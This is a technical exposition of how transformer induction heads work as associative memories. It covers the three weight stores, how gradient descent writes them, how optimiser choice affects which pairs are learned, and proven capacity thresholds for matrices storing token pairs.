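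Without rescaling, the circuit predicts a instead of b after "a b c a". The previous-token head spreads its attention, so some of w₁(a) ends up at every position from 1 to 4. Its coefficient is 0.58 at position 2, 0.27 at position 1 and 0.30 at position 4. In the second layer, position 2 receives 0.27 of the attention, while positions 1 and 4, which both hold a, together receive 0.40, so a scores higher than b. With both key matrices multiplied by 5, position 2 receives 0.97 of the attention, and b scores 0.97 against 0.01 for a. The recall probe would give the key matrices a perfect score with or without rescaling.

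Longer contexts need larger multipliers because more positions with a score of zero take some of the attention. With 256 positions, a multiplier of 5 puts only 0.37 of the attention on the correct one, and reaching 0.98 takes a multiplier of about 9.4. The required multiplier grows with the logarithm of the length, so it stays manageable even for very long texts.

The output store needs rescaling too. If b scores 0.97 and the other 64 characters score close to 0, softmax gives b a probability of 4 per cent. Multiplying W_O² by 10 raises this above 99 per cent.

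### Why the mark needs a remapping

If the previous-token head copied a's embedding to position 2 unchanged, W_O¹ W_V¹ would be the identity and position 2 would hold w_E(b) + w_E(a). The second position of "b a" would hold the same sum, so the model could not distinguish a position whose token is a from one whose token follows a.

In the example, this would break both the search and the output. Position 4 would hold w_E(a) and also w_E(c), copied from position 3, so the induction head would search for both tokens. Positions 1, 2 and 3 would each match one of them and score 1. Position 4 contains both, so it would score 2 and receive the attention. The output store would then return the output embeddings of a and c with equal strength, and not that of b.

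Remapping prevents this because w₁(a) is nearly orthogonal to w_E(a) and to every other token embedding. The matching store can respond to w₁(a) without responding to w_E(a), and the output store can do the reverse, even though both receive the same sum of vectors.

A random matrix is a convenient way to get new directions, but there are others. In a simplified model, Muşat and colleagues append each head's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so the current token and the copied token occupy separate coordinates. They note that this is equivalent to a very wide stream in which all the vectors are almost orthogonal. In their ordinary transformer, where the outputs are added, they identify four subspaces. One contains the original embeddings, another contains what the first head copied, and the other two contain what the second head copied from each of the first two.

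Trained models also seem to use separate directions for the mark. In a replication note published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports that in two-layer attention-only models the previous-token head's OV matrix copies information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual token embeddings. For larger models, *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) proposes that previous-token heads and induction heads pass information through a shared "bridge subspace". It reports matching subspaces among many pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 and several other language models. This fits the role of w₁(k), though it does not show that the heads store a separate outer product for each token.

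### Stored rules and pairs in context

None of the weights in this circuit store the pair (a, b). Each term in the three sums above involves either a single token or two neighbouring positions. A matrix that stored the pair would contain a term such as w_U(b) w_E(a)ᵀ, and a linear feed-forward layer could store the global bigram from a to b this way.

The residual stream at position 2 connects a to b, because w₁(a) and w_E(b) are added together there. The connection lasts only as long as the context. If the context is "a d c a" instead, position 2 holds w₁(a) and w_E(d), and the same weights output d.

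Deleting one term from a table of global bigrams removes the pair (a, b) and leaves the others intact, but no deletion from the three stores does this. If w_E(a) w₁(a)ᵀ is deleted from the matching store, the induction head can no longer find what followed a, whether that was b, d or anything else. Deleting the term for b from the output store prevents the head from predicting b after any token.

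The circuit therefore uses two kinds of memory. The three matrices are weight memory, which stores pairs written during training. The marked positions are context memory, in which w₁(a) is the key and b is the item to retrieve. Context memory is a list of vectors rather than a matrix, and attention searches it at run time, much as a modern Hopfield network retrieves a pattern.

The three stores need far fewer outer products than there are ordered pairs of tokens. For 65 characters and 256 positions, they contain at most 255 + 65 + 65 = 385 outer products and handle all 4,225 ordered pairs of characters. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the matching and output stores would together need 100,000 outer products, compared with 2.5 billion possible pairs.

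When every token can be a trigger, the matching store is in effect a single operation. It can be factored as

W_K² = (Σₖ w_E(k) w_E(k)ᵀ) (W_O¹ W_V¹)ᵀ

The right-hand factor approximately undoes the remapping, and the left-hand factor compares the result with the current token. Together, the 65 pairs amount to the rule "find the position whose previous token matches the current token".

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, explain why the task calls for a rule. Renaming the tokens consistently turns "a b … a" into "u v … u", and the same mechanism should solve both. They describe attention weights in terms of a few elementary matrices. One leaves token embeddings unchanged, and another shifts each positional embedding to the one before. A third maps each token to a fixed partner, which is useful for associations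 that hold throughout the training data. Induction needs the first two matrices but not the third.

The weights may still contain information about particular tokens, because the matching store applies only to the tokens in its sum. Bietti and colleagues trained one model on sequences whose triggers were always a and t. Its induction head attended mainly to tokens that followed an a or a t. When the triggers varied from sequence to sequence, the head responded to any repeated token. The fixed-trigger model had stored which tokens to look for, but not what came after them.

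A matching rule can also work without any list of tokens. In the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, the items and labels are random vectors rather than entries in a fixed vocabulary. After training, the part of the second layer that finds the right label is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it can match vectors that never occurred in training.

### Pairing tokens with "one step back"

The position store contains a separate pair for each position, so a model with 256 positions needs 255 pairs and has none for position 257. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, replace it with

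W_K¹ = Σₖ w_E(k) r₋₁ᵀ

Here r₋₁ is a random vector that stands for "one step back", r₋₂ for "two steps back", and so on. When position t attends to position s, the key of position s is w_E(zₛ) + rₛ₋ₜ, where zₛ is the token at s. The queries and values contain only token embeddings. The score w_E(zₜ)ᵀ W_K¹ (w_E(zₛ) + rₛ₋ₜ) is therefore about 1 if s = t − 1 and about 0 otherwise, for any t.

Wang and Sato write the sum over the possible triggers. This is enough if any token can be a trigger, but if there are only a few fixed triggers, the sum must also include the tokens that can follow them. In "a b c a", b has to attend to the a just before it, so b needs a term even if only a is a trigger.

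All the terms share the same right-hand vector, so the sum equals (Σₖ w_E(k)) r₋₁ᵀ, a single outer product. A head needs only one dimension for it, whereas the absolute version needs as many as are available. But the relative version depends on the tokens. Wang and Sato note that it fails for tokens outside the training distribution, which have no term in the sum, while absolute positions still work for them.

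Wang and Sato trained both versions on sequences of 256 tokens. The relative version learned over 90 per cent of its intended pairs in W_K¹, but the absolute version failed to learn most of its pairs for positions beyond 128. They also trained models on sequences of 128 tokens and tested them on 256. The absolute version was 83 per cent accurate over the first 128 positions and 79 per cent over all 256, and its attention score fell from 0.55 to 0.20. The relative version was 87 and 90 per cent accurate over the same ranges, and its attention score stayed above 0.93.

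Wang and Sato also work out what the circuit predicts when several different tokens have followed the current token q. Suppose that the multipliers on both key matrices are large, and that the output store has a multiplier τ. If f(v) is the number of times that v has followed q in the context, the induction head gives v a score of approximately

τ · f(v) / Σᵥ′ f(v′)

If b has followed a twice and d has followed it once, b scores 2τ/3 and d scores τ/3, wherever in the context the pairs occurred. The formula assumes that the context does not begin with q. If it does, q gains an extra count, which causes the tie between a and b described earlier. A feed-forward layer with the global bigrams would add its own scores to these.

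With small multipliers, the successors' scores depend on their positions. The previous-token head spreads its attention over all earlier tokens, so the marks it leaves are weaker later in the sequence. But the mark at the second successor of q also includes a small contribution from the first occurrence of q. With all multipliers equal to 1 and the first successor at position 20, the second successor scores higher if it comes at position 27 or earlier, and the first scores higher otherwise.

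To test the effect of the counts, Wang and Sato trained a relative-position model on pairs of capitals and countries. They then gave it 1,000 prompts in which the same capital was followed several times by one word and several times by another. The model had not learned these pairs in training. It predicted the first word more often as that word's count increased, and the more frequent prediction switched when the two counts were nearly equal. In some cases it predicted neither word and relied on what it had learned in training.

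### What the construction simplifies

Bietti and colleagues freeze the token, positional and output embeddings at random values, so the vectors that the matrices pair are nearly orthogonal and do not change during training. They also fix the query matrices to the identity, use one full-sized head per layer, and leave out normalisation. These simplifications leave one obvious place for the model to store each pair.

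The trained model closely resembles the construction. When Bietti and colleagues plotted the scores for each matrix, the intended pairs dominated, but the position store was weaker for late positions and the matching store was weaker for some of the rarer triggers, such as capital letters, because training provides less evidence for these pairs. The strengths in the output store were almost uniform.

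In a standard transformer, the three stores are the products W_QK¹, W_QK² and W_OV² rather than single matrices. The output store is then simpler, because W_O² W_V² only needs to pair w_E(k) with w_U(k). The random remapping by W_V² is therefore an artefact of freezing that matrix.

Low-rank factors increase interference because all the pairs have to pass through the head's smaller dimension. Random vectors overlap by about 0.125 in a 64-dimensional head, compared with 0.036 in a 768-dimensional residual stream. The circuit can still form when the factors are learned separately. Muşat and colleagues' ordinary transformer had separate query, key, value and output matrices, and the diagonal line in each matrix product corresponded to one step of the circuit.

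Normalisation shrinks the attention scores. After layer 1, the vector at each position is a sum of four nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1, so its length is about 2, and normalising it halves each component. The attention score is a product of one component from the query and one from the key, so it falls from 1 to 1/4. A larger multiplier on W_K² can make up for this. Bietti and colleagues trained a version with normalisation, learned embeddings and a nonlinear feed-forward layer, and the recall probes gave similar results to those in the simplified model.

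Using several heads makes the stores harder to locate. Bietti and colleagues found that, in a version with four heads per layer, one first-layer head provided most of the previous-token attention, but several second-layer heads shared the induction. In larger models, previous-token attention may also be shared, which would spread the position store across heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a language model in which one head places most of its attention on the previous token, while many others, including heads in the same layer, also give that token substantial weight. The study splits the weight matrices into smaller components and identifies one query component that contributes to this behaviour across heads. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

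Scherlis's replication roughly measures how much of a trained circuit the construction captures. It replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the loss increase from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token avoided 99 per cent of the increase. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact matches of the form "a b … a" avoided about 65 per cent. Adding matches of two tokens in a row, as in "a b c … a b", avoided another 10 per cent. In these small models, the position store almost completely describes the previous-token head, but the matching store leaves out much of what the induction head does.

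## How gradient descent writes the pairs

The three stores in the construction have hand-picked weights, but training can produce much the same sums of outer products. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of weight change that increases the prediction error fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. For a matrix between fixed embeddings, each step adds a sum of outer products to it.

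### Prediction errors as coefficients

Suppose a model uses a matrix W to predict the next token y from the embedding w_E(z) of a token z. The score of token k is w_U(k)ᵀ W w_E(z), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p̂(k | z). The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p̂(y | z), averaged over the training data. Bietti and colleagues derive the gradient of this loss with respect to W in their Lemma 1.

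If the score of k rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate p̂(k | z) − 1 when k is the right answer and p̂(k | z) when it is not. And because the score of k is linear in W, its gradient with respect to W is the outer product w_U(k) w_E(z)ᵀ. Multiplying the two, summing over k and averaging over the data gives

∇L(W) = Σₖ E_z[(p̂(k | z) − p(k | z)) w_U(k) w_E(z)ᵀ]

where p(k | z) is the true probability of k after z and E_z is the average over input tokens. A step of size η subtracts η times this gradient, so it changes the coefficient of the pair (z, k) by

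η p(z) (p(k | z) − p̂(k | z))

The pair gets stronger if the model gives k too little probability after z and weaker if it gives k too much. It stays the same if the probability is right. Pairs whose first token is frequent change faster, because the update is multiplied by p(z).

For example, let W start at zero and let 65 equally frequent tokens each have one fixed successor. The model initially gives every token a probability of 1/65. The first step adds (η/65)(64/65) to the coefficient of each correct pair and subtracts (η/65)(1/65) from the coefficient of each wrong one, so the correct coefficients are 64 times as large in magnitude as the wrong ones.

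After any number of steps, the matrix has the form

W = α₀W₀ + Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ w_U(j) w_E(i)ᵀ

where W₀ is the initial matrix. If W₀ is random, it adds only a little noise to each score in high dimensions. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, changes the coefficients but not the form.

Under gradient descent, the coefficients of the outer products come from the data and the model's errors, so one can calculate them without inspecting the trained matrix. This partly answers the objection that any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products of embeddings if the embeddings span the space.

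The loss is convex in W, so gradient descent with a suitable step size and no weight decay gets close to the minimum. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the predicted probabilities at the minimum match the true ones, so a linear feed-forward layer can learn the global bigrams this way. The lemma requires fixed embeddings. If the embeddings change during training, each step adds outer products of the current embeddings, and the total need not be a simple sum of outer products of the final ones.

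### How averaging removes irrelevant components

Inside a transformer, W receives a sum of several vectors, and most of them may be irrelevant to the prediction. Bietti and colleagues' Lemma 2 therefore allows any input vector x:

∇L(W) = Σₖ p(k) w_U(k) (μ̂ₖ − μₖ)ᵀ

Here p(k) is the probability that the answer is k, and μₖ is the average of x over the examples whose answer is k. The vector μ̂ₖ is the average of p̂(k | x) x over all examples, divided by p(k). It equals μₖ when the model's probabilities p̂(k | x) are correct.

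Their example is an input that contains the answer and a random position, x = w_E(y) + pₜ. The answer y is equally likely to be any of N tokens, and the position t has nothing to do with it. If W starts at zero, all the predicted probabilities are 1/N and μ̂ₖ is simply the overall average μ̄. One step then gives

W₁ = (η/N) Σₖ w_U(k) (μₖ − μ̄)ᵀ

The average input for answer k is μₖ = w_E(k) + p̄, where p̄ is the average positional embedding. The overall average is μ̄ = w̄_E + p̄, where w̄_E is the average token embedding. Subtracting μ̄ from μₖ cancels p̄ and leaves w_E(k) − w̄_E, so the matrix's scores don't depend on position, even though every training input included a positional embedding. For an input with answer y, token y then scores about η/N, and every other token scores at most on the order of η/N².

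The cancellation works because the position is independent of the answer. If some token usually occurred early, early positions would remain in its μₖ − μ̄, and W would store them as evidence for that token. The cancellation also needs a lot of data. With m examples per token and many possible positions, the leftover positional vector has length about 1/√m, or 0.1 for 100 examples.

### Three steps, starting from the output

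Bietti and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to show that three gradient steps can produce all three stores. They consider sequences with one trigger, a, and draw all the tokens uniformly. Each sequence ends at the second occurrence of a, and the loss counts only the prediction of b, the token that followed a the first time. They start the three trainable matrices at zero and update each with one gradient step, first the output store W_O², then the matching store W_K², and finally the position store W_K¹.

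**The output store.** With both key matrices at zero, each head attends equally to every position it can see. W_O² therefore receives an average over the whole sequence, in which b has a share of 1/T. This signal is weak but consistent, because b is always in the context when it is the answer, while the other tokens are no more common than they would be for a different answer. The difference μₖ − μ̄ isolates this signal, and the gradient step pairs each remapped token with its own output embedding.

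The step also writes the spurious pairs mentioned earlier, because the first layer copies a little of b to every position from b onwards. If the first a is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, the paper's formula implies that the spurious pairs are about as strong as the intended ones. While W_O² was zero, changes in attention could not affect the prediction, so the key matrices had no gradient. After the step, the predictions are still close to random, but attending more to the position of b would raise b's score.

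The gradient for the matching store, W_K², depends on which embeddings have a larger share at b's position than at other positions. The first layer still attends uniformly, so each position holds an average of the remapped embeddings of all tokens up to that point. Suppose a is at positions 5 and 20 and b is at position 6. The remapped embedding of a then makes up 1/6 (about 0.17) of the average at position 6, compared with about 0.08 for the sequence as a whole. Other tokens are not overrepresented there on average, so the gradient step pairs a's embedding with its remapped embedding.

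**The position store.** The induction head now attends to positions that carry a's mark, but every position from the first a onwards carries some of it. The model is likely to predict a itself, which is usually wrong. The prediction would improve if the position of b carried more of the mark than the others, which happens if that position attends more to the one before it. The gradient, averaged over sequences with b in different places, pairs every position with its predecessor. In the proof's simplified architecture, this gradient exists only because the matching store makes the second layer's attention depend on the marks.

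The theorem is highly idealised. It assumes unlimited data and nearly orthogonal embeddings. In the second step, only the first layer's outputs act as keys, and only the original embeddings act as queries and values. In the third step, the first layer matches positions but copies only tokens, and a linear approximation replaces the second layer's softmax.

The proof also requires a large vocabulary. For the matching store, the signal is of order 1/T and the error bound is of order T/N, where T is the sequence length and N is the vocabulary size, so the proof guarantees success only if N is much larger than T². In the experiments, N is 65 and T is 256, so N is far smaller than T². Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and expect that a finer analysis would improve it. As it stands, the theorem is better evidence for the order in which the stores develop than for how quickly they develop.

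### Training on the trigger task

In most of the Shakespeare experiments, Bietti and colleagues draw each trigger's successor uniformly from the 65 characters. The accuracies given earlier for one and two layers come from ordinary transformers with one head per layer, trained on sequences with three triggers. To study individual matrices, they use the simplified model with frozen embeddings. Each training batch contains 512 newly generated sequences, so the model cannot memorise them.

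An experiment tested the order of learning with the feed-forward layer removed, training only on the predictable successors of five random triggers and freezing some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. When W_O² was frozen, the key matrices learned nothing. When only W_O² was trained, it learned the correct pairs, as measured by its recall probe, but the model's accuracy stayed poor. W_K² was easier to learn with W_K¹ frozen than W_K¹ was with W_K² frozen, though training them together seemed to help both. This order (W_O², then W_K², then W_K¹) matches the theorem, even though the experiment used finite data, ordinary softmax and many steps.

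They also checked the first step of the theorem separately by estimating μₖ − μ̄ for W_O² from batches of 8,192 tokens. A few batches were enough to recover useful pairs from the uniform average, and higher dimensions made this easier.

When all the matrices were trained together on all tokens, the model learned the global bigrams before it learned induction. This makes sense because the current token's embedding reaches the feed-forward layer directly, whereas the embedding of a trigger's successor is initially mixed into an average. The probe score for W_O² also rose early, but in-context accuracy did not improve much until the scores for the key matrices had risen too. Later in training, the scores for W_O² and the feed-forward layer fell slightly. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer starts to use the induction head's output, in which case the list of intended pairs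 no longer fully describes what the layer does.

Induction developed more slowly with fewer triggers per sequence or with rare fixed triggers, probably because W_O² then received fewer useful examples. It was also slower with random triggers than with fixed ones, because W_K² had more pairs to store. The gradient for W_K² contains the embedding of the current token. With fixed triggers, that token is always one of the same few whenever induction helps, so the trained head responds only to those triggers.

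The variety of successors also mattered. A model trained on uniformly drawn successors did well both on these and on successors drawn from the global bigrams, but a model trained on the bigram successors was less accurate on unusual ones. This is probably because the feed-forward layer already predicts many of the bigram successors, so the prediction error is small and, by the first lemma, the induction head receives little gradient.

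### Why late positions are harder

The position store in the three-step calculation does not give all its pairs the same strength. If t_q is the position of the trigger's first occurrence, the score of position t for the position before it is approximately

C · P(t_q = t − 1) · (1 − 1/t) / t

where C does not depend on t. The factor 1/t appears because each position starts by dividing its attention equally among t positions, so changing one score moves only about 1/t as much attention as it otherwise could. If first occurrences are spread evenly, the pair for position 200 is about a tenth as strong as the pair for position 20.

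In the Shakespeare data, P(t_q = t − 1) also falls with t, because common triggers usually appear early and a later head needs only one earlier occurrence to find the successor. Bietti and colleagues say this is why their probe for positions below 64 improved much faster than the one for later positions. Wang and Sato instead emphasise the factor 1/t and conclude that a model with absolute positions will miss patterns late in a sequence. The worst case for their trained model is a trigger that first appears after position 128, where the model had failed to learn most of its pairs.

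With relative positions, the examples at every t strengthen the same vector r₋₁. Wang and Sato prove that the resulting strength is roughly proportional to

Σₜ P(t_q = t − 1) / t

which is the same wherever the head is in the sequence. Early examples therefore also teach the head what to do at late positions, and this is consistent with the higher recall in their test. However, relative positions remove both causes of the weakness at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from the factor 1/t.

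A weak pair would still pass the recall probe if the embeddings were exactly orthogonal. With random embeddings, interference from the strong early pairs can exceed a weak late pair's score, which may be why the late pairs fail the probe.

### Frequent and rare pairs in a single memory

The same competition occurs within any store if some of its tokens are more common than others. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024) isolate this competition in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* by training a single matrix between fixed embeddings, where each input has one correct output. They track each input's margin, the score of its correct output minus that of a competing output.

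If the embeddings are orthogonal, the pairs do not interfere. With two possible outputs and very small steps, the margin m of an input obeys

dm/dt = c / (1 + eᵐ)

where c is proportional to the input's frequency. Starting from zero, this gives m + eᵐ = 1 + ct, so the margin eventually grows like log(ct). Suppose c is 1 for a common token and 0.01 for a rare one. At time 1 their margins are about 0.44 and 0.005. At time 10,000 they are about 9.2 and 4.6, and the difference stays close to log 100 from then on. The common token learns first, but its prediction error then becomes small and its progress slows, which lets the rare token catch up in relative terms.

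Correlated inputs can make the rare token worse before it gets better. Let two inputs have frequencies p₁ and p₂ and an overlap α, and let each have a different output. A step of size η changes the rare token's margin by an amount proportional to

η [p₂ / (1 + exp(m₂)) − α p₁ / (1 + exp(m₁))]

The first term comes from the rare token's own examples and the second from the common token's. With p₁ = 0.75, p₂ = 0.25 and α = 0.95, the bracket is negative at the start, so the first step teaches the model to give the common token's output for both inputs. Cabannes and colleagues prove that the loss after this step is at least η(αp₁ − p₂)p₂. For η = 10, this bound is about 1.16, compared with a loss of 0.69 before training.

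The spike is temporary. Once the common token's error has shrunk, the rare token's examples dominate the gradient, and both margins become positive and keep growing. The difference between them stays bounded, and for small steps it approaches log(p₁/p₂), about 1.1 here. Larger steps speed up this later stage but cause more oscillation early on, so a brief rise in the loss does not necessarily mean that training has failed.

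Recovery is only guaranteed if the input embeddings are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as inputs. With three inputs in two dimensions, Cabannes and colleagues found cases where minimising the cross-entropy made the matrix lose its most frequent pair. The loss can fall when the probabilities of several other pairs rise, even if the matrix then gets one pair wrong.

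The induction circuit showed similar dynamics in experiments using 16,384 sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 64. When only W_O² was trained, large steps reduced the loss faster but caused some spikes. Training all three stores made the spikes more frequent and the margins of W_O² oscillate more at first, probably because its inputs changed as the attention heads developed. The margins then rose together, partly because all the successors were equally common.

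### Limited data and long sequences

Lemma 2 removes irrelevant components by averaging over unlimited data. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much data is enough when the embeddings are random and the vocabulary is larger than the dimension. A one-layer model receives a sequence of L random tokens, one of which carries a special marking vector, and has to find this token and output its partner. The task resembles the second half of the induction circuit with the marks already in place, except that the partners stay the same throughout training.

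The model takes three gradient steps, on the value matrix, then on the combined key and query matrix, then on the value matrix again. As in the theorem for induction, a rough output memory comes first and provides the signal for attention. For a vocabulary of V tokens and n training sequences, Vural and colleagues prove that these steps succeed, apart from logarithmic factors, if

d² ≳ max(V, V^(2/3) L^(8/3) / n^(4/3))

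The first term is the number of parameters needed to store the pairs at all. The second reflects the difficulty of finding the marked token in limited data. It comes mainly from the average token embedding, which is not exactly zero and does not cancel completely in a finite sample. More data or more dimensions can compensate for longer sequences.

If the sequence length grows in proportion to V and the number of sequences only slightly faster than V, d² must grow like V². The embedding dimension must then grow in proportion to the vocabulary, which removes the advantage of packing many nearly orthogonal embeddings into fewer dimensions. In simulations of this case, the required d² grew as V^2.02. With n proportional to V^1.5, the exponent fell to 1.42, close to the predicted 1.32. These fits use the points where accuracy reached 10 to 15 per cent, so they show where learning begins rather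 than where it is complete.

Longer training reduces the number of parameters needed. Vural and colleagues also ran 16 passes over the data with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The required number of parameters fell close to the minimum, although more data and shorter sequences still helped. The exponents in the formula therefore apply to the start of training and probably overstate how many parameters a fully trained model needs.

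### Optimisers that strengthen rare pairs

The choice of optimiser also affects which pairs the matrix stores first. In the first gradient step, each pair's coefficient is proportional to its frequency, so common pairs dominate. Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, decomposes the gradient into orthogonal directions and makes their strengths equal. If the embeddings are orthonormal, the directions are the pairs and the strengths are essentially their frequencies, so one step of Muon turns a frequency-weighted sum into a Hebbian sum.

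*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) studies this orthogonal case, with as many dimensions as facts. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) allows random embeddings and far more pairs than dimensions. It assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common pair is proportional to i^(−α), with α > 1, which resembles the distribution of words in natural language.

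After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the score of pair i is proportional to its frequency, which falls as i^(−α), while the most common pairs cause interference of order 1/√d. Pair i can therefore be retrieved only if i^(−α) is larger than about 1/√d, which gives roughly d^(1/(2α)) pairs. One step of Muon gives about d^(1 + 1/(2α)). For α = 1.5, doubling the dimension multiplies the number of pairs by about 1.26 for gradient descent and 2.52 for Muon. Muon matches Newton's method here, even though only Newton's method uses second derivatives of the loss.

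Muon needs large batches to achieve this, because no optimiser can store a pair that the batch doesn't contain. A batch of B examples contains only about B^(1/α) distinct pairs. Ordinary gradient descent stops benefiting from larger batches at a size of about √d, and Muon at about d^(α + 1/2).

The advantage also shrinks as training continues. Kim and colleagues estimate that gradient descent catches up over more steps if its step size increases on a suitable schedule, because common pairs contribute less and less to the gradient once the model predicts them well. This part of the analysis simplifies by treating each pair as either fully learned or not learned at all, but simulations with the exact Muon updates mostly agree with its results.

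They then compared the optimisers on a version of the induction task in which some triggers or successors were much more common than others. Each 24-token sequence contained two trigger–successor pairs, and each pair appeared twice. They trained two-layer transformers on this skewed data and tested them on triggers and successors drawn uniformly. The transformers trained with Muon were more accurate than those trained with AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, or with stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on random batches. Muon and AdamW performed about equally when the training frequencies were uniform, but AdamW deteriorated much more as they became skewed. This supports the idea that Muon helps by strengthening rare pairs.

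The batch-size prediction was less accurate in this test. The theory for a single memory predicts that Muon benefits from larger batches for longer, but Muon reached near-perfect accuracy at smaller batch sizes than the other two optimisers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the task and the training setup. In the single-memory simulations, Muon also fell behind Newton's method when the input embeddings varied much more in some directions than in others. Trained embeddings often vary this way, so the results for random embeddings may overstate Muon's advantage in language models.

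Longer training changes how the matrix stores its pairs as well as how many it stores. A single gradient step on a simpler loss, the correlation loss, produces the Hebbian sum, whose scores for correct outputs are high on average but vary widely. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) find in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* that the optimal matrix, when nearly full, instead raises each correct score to just above the highest score that a competitor is likely to reach, which lets it store more pairs.

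## How many pairs a matrix can hold

Every pair added to a matrix interferes with the recall of the others, so a d-by-d matrix can hold only a limited number of pairs. The limit depends on the embeddings, on what counts as successful recall, and on whether the matrix is the best possible one or the one that a particular rule, such as the Hebbian sum, produces.

### The capacity question

The standard version of the problem has n input vectors u₁, …, uₙ and n output vectors v₁, …, vₙ in d dimensions. Their entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the partner of uᵢ is vᵢ. Under top-1 retrieval, a matrix W succeeds if

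vᵢᵀ W uᵢ > vⱼᵀ W uᵢ for every i and every j ≠ i

These are n(n − 1) inequalities, and W fails if it violates even one of them. The recall probe is more lenient because it reports the fraction of pairs that pass.

Whether some matrix W can satisfy all the inequalities depends on n and d. W may depend on the vectors in any way, so an upper limit on n applies to every training method. Because the vectors are random, such a matrix exists only with some probability. In high dimensions, this probability drops from almost 1 to almost 0 as n passes a threshold, which is called the capacity.

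### Estimating the threshold

Barnfield and colleagues give a short heuristic for the threshold, using the same sizes as the earlier estimate for the Hebbian sum. The correct partner scores about 1, and interference from the other pairs gives the wrong candidates' scores a spread of about √n/d. The two larger contributions of size 1/√d become unimportant once n is much larger than d.

The correct partner has to beat the highest of the wrong candidates, not just a typical one. If the scores are roughly Gaussian with spread σ, a given candidate exceeds zσ with a probability of about e^(−z²/2). Among n candidates, about n·e^(−z²/2) exceed that level, and this number falls to 1 when z = √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. The highest wrong score is therefore about

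√(2 log n) · √n/d = √(2n log n)/d

Recall fails when this reaches 1, which happens at

d² = 2n log n

For d = 128, the formula gives about 1,160 pairs, or one pair for every 14 entries of the matrix.

Giorlandino and colleagues reach the same scale with a counting argument. A matrix fixed in advance retrieves a given pair by chance with probability 1/n. If the pairs were independent, it would retrieve all n with probability (1/n)ⁿ = e^(−n log n). The d² adjustable entries must compensate for this small probability, which suggests that n log n can be at most some multiple of d², though the argument does not determine the multiple.

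### Two papers and one constant

The heuristic has two gaps. It applies to a typical input, but retrieval has to succeed for all n inputs. It also uses the spread of the wrong scores under the Hebbian sum, and a better matrix might reduce that spread.

Earlier work had come close to the right scale. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that the Hebbian sum retrieves all n pairs if d² exceeds n times some power of log n. They also trained matrices of different sizes and found that d² grew in proportion to n log n, where n was the largest number of pairs at which accuracy stayed at 99 per cent or more.

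Two groups then worked on the constant independently in 2026. Barnfield and colleagues first proved upper and lower bounds of order n log n that did not match, and conjectured that the true constant was 2. Giorlandino and colleagues studied a more tractable "decoupled" version of the problem. In the original, all inputs share the same candidate outputs, so the inequalities are strongly correlated. In the decoupled version, each input has its own independent set of n candidates. They calculated the capacity of this version with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but is not a proof. They found a threshold of n log n/d² = 1/2, which is equivalent to the conjectured constant of 2.

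In simulations, the original and decoupled problems had nearly identical accuracy curves, and the trained matrices had similar singular values and score distributions. A revised version of Barnfield and colleagues' paper then proved the threshold for the original problem. As n and d grow, the probability that some matrix retrieves every pair tends to 1 if d² stays above 2n log n by a fixed percentage, and to 0 if it stays below by a fixed percentage. Building on this work, Giorlandino and colleagues proved the threshold for the decoupled problem too. ChatGPT helped one of the two groups sharpen its bounds to the exact constant, and Claude generated the first version of the other group's argument.

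The proof that a good matrix exists starts from the Hebbian sum, which retrieves most pairs just above the threshold but fails on a small fraction. Barnfield and colleagues set aside some of the d coordinates, build the Hebbian sum on the rest, and find the pairs with a small or negative margin. They then store only these pairs again in the reserved coordinates, giving each a weight that makes up its shortfall in margin. Because the reserved coordinates are independent of the others, this second step causes little new interference.

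This construction is useful for the proof but impractical, because the reserved share of the coordinates, (log n)^(−1/8), tends to zero so slowly that it is still about a half when n is 10¹⁰⁰. In practice, one can train the matrix on the cross-entropy loss. Barnfield and colleagues show that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero, the minimiser retrieves every pair whenever some matrix can.

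The impossibility proof rewrites each inequality as a condition on the matrix (vᵢ − vⱼ)uᵢᵀ. Multiplying its entries by the matching entries of W and adding the products must give a positive total. Suppose some combination of these matrices, with positive coefficients, equals the zero matrix. The same combination of the totals must then be zero, which is impossible if every total is positive, so no W can satisfy all the inequalities. Barnfield and colleagues prove that such coefficients almost certainly exist below the threshold. Their limit holds even if the entries of W have unlimited precision.

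### Why the Hebbian sum holds fewer

Barnfield and colleagues prove that d² above 8n log n is enough for the Hebbian sum to store n pairs. In 128 dimensions this gives about 350 pairs, less than a third of the optimum.

The difference arises because the correct scores of a Hebbian sum vary as much as the wrong ones. They average 1, but each has a spread of about √n/d. By the same calculation as before, the lowest of the n correct scores is about 1 − √(2n log n)/d, while the highest wrong score for an ordinary input is about √(2n log n)/d. The two meet at 1/2 when

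√(2n log n)/d = 1/2, or d² = 8n log n

Beyond this point, the unluckiest pairs are no longer recalled correctly. Most still are, because a typical correct score of 1 stays above the incorrect scores until d² falls to 2n log n. The Hebbian sum's fourfold disadvantage in d² therefore applies to perfect recall and shrinks if a few errors are acceptable.

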